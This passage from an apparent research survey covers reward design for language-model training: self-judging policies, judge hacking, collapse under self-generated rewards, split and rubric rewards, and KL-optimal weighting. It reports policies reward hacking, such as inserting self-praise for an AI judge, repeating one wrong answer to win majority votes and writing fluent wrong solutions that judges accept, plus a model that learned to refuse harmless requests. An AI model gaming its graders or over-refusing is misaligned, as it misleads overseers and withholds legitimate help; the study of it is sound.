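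The other problem is deciding when to collect new labels. Collecting them very often wastes information in the labels already collected, while waiting too long lets the policy move to answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Casper and colleagues were writing about ordinary RLHF, where the policy affects the reward model only through data. When a model judges its own answers, training the policy also changes the reward model directly, because the two share weights.

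*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) measured a loss of accuracy in a model rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 answers, its choice was correct 60.3% of the time before training and 52.6% after, with a drop in all six runs. Adding a bonus for exploration recovered 56% of the loss.

### Collapse in longer runs

Most reports of collapse involve rewards simpler than a written verdict. One example is majority voting, in which the model answers a problem several times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, cites an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

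Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and every answer is wrong. Two of the answers are 12, and the other six are all different. If the reward is 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, the six scattered answers correctly get 0, so six of the eight rewards are right. If training then makes all eight answers 12, every reward is wrong, but the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 1.

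In one run that the review describes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In another, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how a policy can exploit majority voting by putting the same wrong answer in the final answer box every time. The policy's scores on coding and general knowledge stayed about the same, which suggests that it had learned a trick for mathematics problems and kept its other abilities.

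Another common reward is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. It rewards the policy for text that is predictable to it, so it is an extreme form of the bias towards typical answers. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty rose in two small models while their accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell to zero. *Co-rewarding* found that training with this reward also damaged performance on coding and general knowledge.

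These methods can help for a while. According to *Checking the Checkers*, majority voting on a small set of problems raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. But in one large comparison that used a full training corpus, every reward of this type eventually led to collapse, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent it.

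It is unclear how far this applies to URPO or DeepSeek-V4. A policy can maximise majority agreement or self-certainty even if all its answers are wrong, whereas URPO also rewards its judge for matching human or AI preferences. SCORE is a closer parallel because it also rewards agreement, and it collapsed in one setting.

### Outside evidence as an anchor

The usual reply to these worries is to keep some evidence in training that the policy can't influence. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this for agents that fix bugs in software. Tests decide whether an attempt passes. The policy only compares attempts with the same test result, and the reward is

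R = V + r

where V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and r comes from the policy's ranking. In the main experiments, r was between −0.15 and 0.15 for failed attempts and 0 for successful ones, so a failure could never outscore a success. The ranking also lets the policy learn from tasks where every attempt fails.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 32.1% to 34.7%. In a shorter run, it raised the rate from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random values of r gave 30.9%, so the gain depended on the content of the rankings. When comparing attempts, but not when making them, the policy saw the correct fix, which reduces the risk that it misses its own errors.

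A small set of labels can serve as an anchor if developers choose it well. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer environment would output. The model could raise its score from an AI judge by inserting praise for its own prediction. To prevent this, the developers took part of the reward from a rule-based check, which praise can't affect, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output is fully determined.

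Adding checkable rewards to anchor a learned judge sometimes fails. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports on an experimental version of its model trained against a separate learned judge. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the source text. Mixing checkable rewards back in did not work. The developers warn that the effective mixture of rewards is the one left after filtering. Suppose half the groups of answers are scored by a pass-or-fail check and half by a judge with a finer scale, and training discards every group whose scores are all equal. If 60% of the checked groups tie and none of the judged ones do, the checks supply only 29% of the remaining groups.

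### Is a frozen judge safer?

Freezing the judge keeps its standard from drifting. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, gives two reasons to freeze it: a changing reward can destabilise training, and a fixed one makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. But the judge's flaws also remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them throughout training. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a frozen judge ten times its size ended up giving generic replies with no content.

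Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this in more detail. Small Qwen2.5 policies solved school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge estimated whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Training used no KL penalty. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

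| Frozen judge | Skill at start | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84.4% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76.2% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 75.9% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
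| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.0% | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Every judge came to accept far more wrong solutions, and none improved the policy by a detectable amount. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly improve this policy either, but it didn't cause the steep falls seen with the weaker judges. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers directly raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and no judge produced a similar gain. The wrong solutions the judges accepted were usually fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

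Better judges can take longer to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned first, the policies' scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. Most of the rise came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably found an effective way to score highly. Since gpt-oss-120b is also a language model, these results can't show whether the answers got better or had started to fool both judges.

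*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compares two policies trained with self-certainty as the reward, one scored by the fixed base model and the other by its own current weights. The first learned to exploit its scorer at around step 100, while the second trained stably for 150 steps. This result favours self-scoring, but 150 steps is short, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that self-certainty rewards from the current policy collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

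Cooper's separately updated reward model also held up longer than a frozen one, and a program supplied it with correct labels. Updating a judge therefore seems to help when the updates add new information about which answers are right, and otherwise seems only to delay the problem. A cleaner experiment would compare three judges that start from the same model. One would stay frozen, one would be updated separately, and the third would be the policy itself. The two that change would be trained on the same labels.

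A compromise is to use a frozen copy of the policy as the judge and replace it periodically. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* leaves alternating updates of this sort to future work. The judge's standard would stay fixed between replacements, but each new copy would carry over any drift in the policy unless the developer first tested it on human labels.

### Do separate weights make a judge independent?

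A separate judge built from the policy's base model still shares the policy's pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of shared pretraining on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. The members of some ensembles were pretrained separately, while the members of others differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both types worked better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised best. Even those did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes.

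Casper and colleagues suggest watching for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models as a sign that the policy has moved beyond what the models can judge. This check misses answers that all the members overrate, because the members agree with each other.

Wang's results suggest that a judge from another family isn't necessarily harder to fool. The judge that was fooled least came from Qwen2.5, the same family as the policy. Among three judges that started with nearly equal skill, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended up accepting 86% of wrong solutions, the larger Llama judge 76% and the larger OLMo judge 89%. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge, the judge's initial skill was a better guide than its family to how badly it would be fooled, with a correlation of −0.69.

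A judge that shares the policy's base model can still pass on something that a judge with a different base doesn't. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen policies generate lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a separate copy of the policy's base model with an added preference for some animal, for example through an instruction saying that it loves elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. No list could contain the animals' names, and the policy never received any text from the judge.

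Kim and Choi then compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of the 48 set-ups, the policy's own preference moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in some set-ups they had no effect on which animal the policy named when asked. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. Those judges' animal preferences also affected which lists they favoured, but these were not the lists that would have moved the policy's preference.

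They repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that these preferences could carry over into the policy's answers. A judge with separate weights is therefore not fully independent of the policy when both come from the same base model. The two findings give developers competing considerations when choosing a judge. One from another model family may prevent this hidden transfer, but it is only useful if it can also tell right answers from wrong ones.

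### Can the policy tell what its judge rewards?

A model that scores its own answers must represent what earns a high score in the same weights it uses to write them. It may be able to use this information while writing. It could then learn to exploit the scoring more easily than a policy that has to infer what a separate judge scores highly from rewards alone.

Sharing weights gives the policy only limited access to its judge. Under GRPO the score enters training as a plain number, and no gradient flows from the verdict back into the answer. The model also judges under a different prompt, so the features it uses for judging may not be active when it writes. Policies also learn to exploit judges that don't share their weights, as Wang's did within tens of steps, so the remaining question is whether sharing weights makes this faster or more thorough. Access can also be useful. In Self-Guide,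 the model's assessments of its own progress helped even when they earned no reward.

The worry rests on this kind of reasoning about mechanisms and has much less experimental support than sliding standards or collapse. OpenAI describes a method that could be adapted to test it. Researchers train a model on invented documents stating that the graders used in training reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, but that another authority, such as a fictional EU law, requires ordinary loops. The model can't satisfy both, so its code shows which one it follows. Without the opposing authority, a model might write more list comprehensions just because the documents mentioned them so often.

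Researchers could run this test on two policies trained from the same base model with the same data, one that judges its own answers and one that has a separate judge. Comparing the results would show whether sharing weights makes a policy more likely to follow its grader.

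## When does it help to split a reward into parts?

A developer can train the policy on one overall score or on a separate score for each quality of an answer. Overall preferences are easy to collect because a labeller only has to pick the better of two answers. But the choice doesn't show how the labeller weighed one fault against another.

### What one preference hides

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn and how long it will take to heal. Answer A covers both points but gets the healing time wrong. Answer B is accurate but leaves the healing time out. Which answer labellers choose depends on whether they treat the error or the omission as worse.

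If 60% of labellers choose response A over response B, a Bradley–Terry reward model should score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether every labeller found the choice close, or 60% thought an error in A was trivial and 40% thought it was dangerous. A different group of labellers could reverse the gap without the developer deciding to change its priorities. As with InstructGPT, the developer has no explicit weight to adjust, so it needs new labels to change the priorities.

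If separate models scored accuracy and completeness, the choice between A and B would depend on the weights in the sum. Those weights don't translate directly into how the trained policy behaves, but anyone can see and debate them.

Narrow questions may also get more consistent answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which describes DeepMind's Sparrow, tested this on about 1,100 conversations with an earlier version of the model. Raters checked each conversation against a list of specific rules and a general rule forbidding harmful statements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

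DeepMind then trained two classifiers on the same rule-by-rule labels. One predicted whether a conversation broke a particular rule, which it was given along with the conversation. The other predicted only whether a conversation broke any rule. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Some of this gap may come from the output layers, since the first classifier produced "Yes" or "No" through the language model's normal output layer, while the second used a new one.

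### Adding the parts together

Sparrow has 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body. Each rater got one rule, tried to lead the model into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations and used them, with some ordinary ones, to train a rule model that estimates the probability that Sparrow followed a given rule. Raters also chose the best of several replies, and about 73,000 such comparisons trained the preference models. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply is

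R = P + (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n − penalties

where P is the preference score, Rᵢ is the score for rule i, and the penalties discourage long or badly formatted replies.

A preference score can be any number, while a rule score is a probability between 0 and 1. If preference scores typically varied by 2 and the average rule score by 0.05, the preference score would determine almost every comparison. DeepMind therefore rescales both kinds of score with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them.

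Sparrow also uses the scores when it answers a user. It writes eight replies and picks the best with a different formula, which multiplies the preference score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Suppose four rules apply. One reply has a 95% chance of following each of three rules and a 5% chance of following the fourth, while another has a 70% chance of following each of the four. The first reply has the higher ordinary average (0.725 to 0.70), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.70 to 0.46), because one very low probability pulls a geometric mean down sharply.

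Training on preference alone made raters like the replies much more, but the model also broke more rules. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and raters still preferred the replies to those of the untrained model. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where raters tried to make it do so. The drop in violations shows that rule labels contain information that preferences lack, but DeepMind didn't train a single reward model on both kinds of label, so we can't tell whether the rules need their own score.

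The separate scores helped locate the remaining problems. Training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind attributes this partly to having collected less data for these rules. The amount of data can't fully explain it, since medical advice had 1,168 ratings and the rule about staying on topic had 850. DeepMind also notes that web searches often turned up convincing support for medical claims, and that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rules. These raters may have chosen rule-breaking replies without knowing it, in which case the preference score worked against the rule score.

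### Using one score at a time

According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to do well on both. A single model would have to recognise whether a prompt was adversarial as well as which answer was better. Adding the two scores would let a very helpful answer make up for being somewhat unsafe. Meta avoided this by using only one of the scores for each answer.

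Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Labellers also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, and the training loss pushes the two answers' scores further apart when the preference is strong. This keeps some information that a choice alone would lose, such as whether the decision was close.

Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model, and their training data overlapped. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety pairs.

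The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting the labeller's choice.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one answer significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness and safety models each did best on their own subject, which Touvron and colleagues take as support for the split. But the helpfulness model had more mixed training data, which makes it the closest in the comparison to a single combined model, and it was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on safety. The comparison didn't include a model trained on all the data in equal parts, so the case for two models rests mostly on how badly the safety model judged helpfulness.

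The rule chooses between the safety score S and the helpfulness score H, both between 0 and 1.

- If Meta has tagged the prompt as one that might lead to an unsafe answer, or if S is below 0.15, the reward is S.
- Otherwise the reward is H.

Meta then converts the result to a scale without limits, normalises it and subtracts the KL penalty.

On an ordinary prompt, an answer with H at 0.9 and S at 0.16 gets a reward of 0.9. If S falls to 0.14, the reward drops to 0.14. Above the threshold, raising S from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't increase the reward. The rule can also rank a perfectly safe but useless answer below one it flagged as unsafe. If the safe answer has H at 0.05, it gets 0.05, while the flagged answer gets 0.14.

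On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. A higher threshold would catch more of them and would also replace the helpfulness score for more harmless answers. Meta couldn't have measured this trade-off as directly with one overall reward model.

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering, and chose which reward score to apply based only on the query. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. To get the helpfulness preferences, DeepSeek had another of its models, V3, judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the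 safety model also scores the reasoning before it.

The helpfulness model learns from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. The safety model learns from labels on individual answers, so its scores have a fixed meaning and it can give every answer in a group a low score. This suits safety because all the answers in a group may be dangerous.

Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scores the answer, so the two scores never have to be balanced for one answer. But if a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is in the safety dataset, a refusal can score as well as a useful warning. If it is in the helpfulness dataset, there is no separate check on whether the answer is safe.

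### Does splitting improve the trade-off?

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared split rewards with a single preference reward. Its method, TARS, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about whether a request is harmful. Answers to harmful prompts get a safety reward from a moderation tool, which scores them for categories such as hate and violence. The reward is 1 if the highest category score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. Answers to harmless prompts get a reward from a general preference model.

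They trained with 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful ones from 10% to 90%. They then measured how often each model resisted four kinds of attack and how often it answered harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Plotting these two rates against each other gives a Pareto front, the set of results where a model can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues also used the general preference model on the harmful prompts. This gave trade-offs close to those of the split rewards. Combining the two approaches shifted the trade-off curve, but the researchers judged it equivalent. The split rewards covered a wider range, including safer models that refused more harmless requests.

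Kim and colleagues recommend splitting, and the wider range helps a developer who wants to choose how cautious a model should be. But the experiment doesn't show that splitting makes a model safer at the same level of helpfulness. It also used one small model and one preference model, and a preference model trained on more safety data might have reached the cautious end of the range as well.

### Rubrics as many small rewards

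Sparrow's 23 rules apply to every conversation, whereas a rubric gives each prompt its own criteria. For the question about the burn, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to recommending cool running water and a weight of 2 to giving a realistic healing time. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the answer earns.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for about 100,000 questions based on scientific and technical documents. A language model wrote 5 to 10 weighted criteria for each. During training, the policy received only the question, while a frozen judge also received the source passage. The judge, like Cooper's reward model, could therefore check facts it had not learned in training.

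One advantage of splitting a reward into parts is that attempts can earn partial credit. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail a pass-or-fail test, but a rubric can still score an attempt that meets three criteria higher than one that meets none.

Several verdicts can also be less noisy than one. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total falls by a factor of

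(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

where the w's are the weights. Five criteria with equal weights cut the variance by a factor of 5. With weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the factor is only 1.9, because one verdict decides most of the score. Errors that all the verdicts share, such as a weakness for confident prose, don't average out at all.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way raised its score on new questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. The same judge gave the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's biases. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not included in the training data, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9%. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so part of this gain may come from learning to answer in the expected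 format. Bhattarai and colleagues ran the training once and didn't compare it with training on a single overall score from the same judge. Their result shows that training on rubrics can work, but not how much of the gain comes from splitting the reward.

They also list cases where a rubric is the wrong tool: a quality that people can only judge as a whole, a subject where only experts could write the criteria, and a project where judging would cost more than everything else.

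That last problem is common, because scoring eight answers on ten criteria can take 80 verdicts for one prompt. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the cost with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model takes the question, the answer and one criterion as input, and a small classifier turns its internal vector into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained the classifier on 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43.

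This small model's agreement with GPT-4o, measured by macro-F1, was 0.443 when it had to write its verdicts as text and 0.835 when it used the classifier. As the judge in reinforcement learning, the classifier raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts gave a score of 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because GPT-4o supplied its training labels and also graded the final policies.

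Classifiers built on larger models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but produced worse policies, which scored 0.588 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.506 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues found that the larger classifiers more often gave scores near the limit of the scale, so scores within a group of answers differed less. Razin and colleagues likewise found that a reward model's scores need to be spread out as well as accurate.

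### Replacing points with an estimate of quality

Adding up points treats a criterion the same whether almost every answer meets it or almost none does. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. They assume that each answer has one underlying quality z, and that its chance of meeting criterion j is

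Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior centred on 0.

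Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discrimination. An answer that meets the first two would tie with one that meets the last two if each criterion were worth the same number of points. With a standard normal prior, the first answer's estimated quality is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25. The second is lower because, among fairly good answers, failing the easiest criterion counts against an answer more than passing the hardest counts in its favour.

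A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy trained with the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on summed points, averaged over four datasets. On the harder criteria in two of these datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. With two other policies, the average differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version once, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary between runs.

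A clearer benefit is that the method needs less judging. It can predict which unchecked criterion would be most informative about the current answers and send only that one to the judge. With half of the criteria checked, its average score was within 0.1 points of the average from summing points across all of them, and judging time fell by about 49% on the two datasets where it was measured.

This approach gives up some of the developer's control over how much each criterion counts, which is part of the appeal of splitting a reward. A rubric's points reflect how much a criterion matters to the developer, while discrimination measures how well it predicts overall quality. Suppose one criterion is that a medical answer doesn't recommend a dangerous dose. If good and bad answers violate it about equally often, it has low discrimination and little effect on the reward, however serious a dangerous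 dose would be. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so it isn't designed for rubrics whose criteria conflict, such as thoroughness and brevity. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several qualities could handle these.

### Splitting up the work of evaluation

The systems described so far score each quality of an answer separately, and a person or a model can judge each quality directly. Some tasks are too hard to judge this way. For example, a person can't tell from looking at a computer chip's design whether the chip will overheat, even when asked only about heat.

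Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* for such tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The developer first trains helper models on smaller tasks that people can evaluate. One helper might estimate the chip's temperature, another might estimate its lifetime, and a third might look for security flaws. Each helper has its own reward model, trained on human feedback about its task. A person then uses the helpers' reports to judge the whole chip, and the developer trains the chip designer's reward model on these judgements. If a helper's task is too hard to evaluate, the developer can train further helpers for it.

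Sparrow's rule scores go straight into a formula, whereas in recursive reward modelling the helpers' reports go to a person, who still gives one overall judgement. The reports are meant to make that judgement better informed, but they don't reveal how the person weighs heat against security. A developer could combine the two approaches by having people use the helpers' reports to score each quality separately.

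The proposal depends on evaluation being easier to break up than the original task, and on the helpers being reliable. If a judgement needs four reports and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 81% of the time. Helpers with narrower tasks would also not be looking for faults that appear only when the parts are combined, such as a cooling system that keeps the chip safe but creates a security hole.

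Sparrow includes a limited form of assisted evaluation. It can search the web, and raters see the passage it found next to its reply, so they can check a claim without doing their own research. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters judged 78% of its replies to be plausible and supported by the passage. But Sparrow chooses the evidence used to judge its own replies, a problem that a separate helper would avoid.

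### Separate models or separate heads?

A developer with several sub-rewards has to decide how many parameters the models for those sub-rewards should share, just as with the policy and the reward model. Meta trained two separate reward models for Llama 2. Another option is one trunk with several heads, each giving a different score. Sparrow combines several kinds of sharing.

Its rule model doesn't need a separate head for each rule, because the rule is part of the prompt. Giving each of the 23 rules its own 16 top layers would add 368 layers, whereas all the rules can share one set of 16. The conversation comes before the rule in the prompt, so the model processes the conversation once and then only the rest of the prompt for each rule. A new rule therefore adds little computation. The model can also apply what it learns from a rule with many examples to one with few, which may be why it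 did so well with limited data. Xie and colleagues' classifier also uses one set of weights for every criterion.

One of Sparrow's preference models has several heads. The main one predicts which reply raters prefer, and the others predict whether a reply is plausible and whether the evidence supports it. The extra heads don't contribute to the reward, but training them improved the preference predictions.

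DeepMind used two preference models during reinforcement learning because they worked better than one. One was trained on all the comparisons, and the other only on replies without evidence. DeepMind hoped that more data would make a single model possible.

With simple heads, the split makes no difference to what the final reward can represent. If h is the trunk's vector and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two heads, then

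w₁(h · W₁) + w₂(h · W₂) = h · (w₁W₁ + w₂W₂)

The right-hand side is an ordinary reward model with one head. Splitting the reward lets each head learn from its own labels and lets the developer change w₁ and w₂ without retraining. But the heads share a trunk, so if the trunk gives a true and a false answer the same vector, each head gives both answers the same score. Separate models could make different mistakes, but only to the extent that their training or starting weights differ.

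Training the trunk through several heads can also bring back conflicting gradients, while freezing it limits each head to the features the trunk already has.

### Overlaps, gaps and extra targets

Overlapping criteria penalize the same fault more than once. Sparrow has separate rules against insults, attacks on someone's identity, and hate or harassment in general. A reply that mocks a user's nationality breaks all three, while a reply with bad financial advice breaks one. The developer may well want a larger penalty for the first reply, but the formula's weights don't show that there is one, because every rule has the same weight of 1/n.

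Yazdani and colleagues looked for overlap in rubrics by testing whether verdicts on two criteria were still correlated after controlling for the answer's overall quality. Among pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that were still correlated was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance. Their method assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so it also counts repeated criteria as extra evidence.

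A list of criteria can also be incomplete. When raters tried to get harmful statements of any kind from the model that preceded Sparrow, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. The rate would be lower in normal use, since these raters were deliberately provoking the model.

Scoring replies one at a time can't correct harms that appear only across many replies, however many rules there are. DeepMind tested for stereotypes with questions that don't give enough information to answer, using a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer with a definite choice follows the stereotype. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the model said less often that it didn't know. Each reply might pass the rule against stereotypes while the overall pattern gets worse.

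An overall score can capture some of what the separate criteria miss, as Sparrow's preference score partly does. But raters also notice insults and false claims when they compare replies, so the preference score overlaps with the rules. Adding an overall score therefore reduces the gaps between criteria but increases double counting.

Every sub-reward is also another target for reward hacking. For example, a policy might satisfy a criterion about mentioning risks by ending every answer with the same vague warning. If that is one of 20 equal criteria, the trick earns only 5% of the points, whereas a trick that works on a single overall judge could earn them all. But the policy can learn a different trick for each criterion. Even with separate learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek found that longer training could lead to reward hacking. It therefore used those rewards only in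 the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

A model can exploit a missing sub-reward just as easily. When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts with the safety reward, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became very short. The model had learned to refuse, and it also refused harmless requests. After they added harmless prompts with a reward for helpful answers, refusing everything no longer maximized the reward.

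## How do the weights change what the policy is trained towards?

Developers who split a reward into parts must then combine the parts, usually with a weighted sum. The effect of the weights also depends on the KL penalty, the starting policy and the units of each score, so the weights can't be read simply as priorities. The training objective has an exact solution that shows how these factors combine.

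### The best policy for a given set of weights

For a single prompt, the standard objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers y, and r(y) is now the weighted sum of the sub-rewards. Consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

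J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same whatever π is. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. With the weighted sum written out, it is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y)) / β) / Z

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the policy has only three possible answers, each with a starting probability of one third. The table shows each answer's scores and its probability under the best policy when β is 0.2. The helpfulness weight is listed first.

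| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weights 0.5/0.5 | Weights 0.7/0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: an effective but dangerous method | 1 | 0 | 38% | 74% |
| B: a vague method with some precautions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23% | 16% |
| C: advice to call a professional, with no other help | 0 | 1 | 38% | 10% |

With equal weights, the totals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing them by β gives 2.5, 2 and 2.5. The exponentials of these are 12.2, 7.4 and 12.2, and dividing each exponential by their sum gives the probabilities. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's total is 0.4 higher than C's, so training multiplies the odds of A against C by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4.

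B keeps a sizeable probability even though its total is never the highest. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty can still produce every answer the starting model could. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives one top-scoring answer would be optimal.

The formula also relates the combined policy to policies trained on one reward each. The best policy for helpfulness alone would write A about 95% of the time, B 5% and C less than 1%. The best policy for safety alone would swap the percentages for A and C. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that when the weights sum to 1, the best policy for the weighted sum is a weighted product of these single-reward policies. With equal weights, the combined probability of each answer is the square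 root of the product of its two single-reward probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. This gives B its 23%, whereas choosing one of the two policies at random for each user would leave it at 5%.

### Weights, beta and the starting policy

The weights appear in the formula only after division by β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. With weights of 1 and 1 and β at 0.2, the best policy writes A 42% of the time, C 42% and B 16%, the same as with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and β at 0.1.

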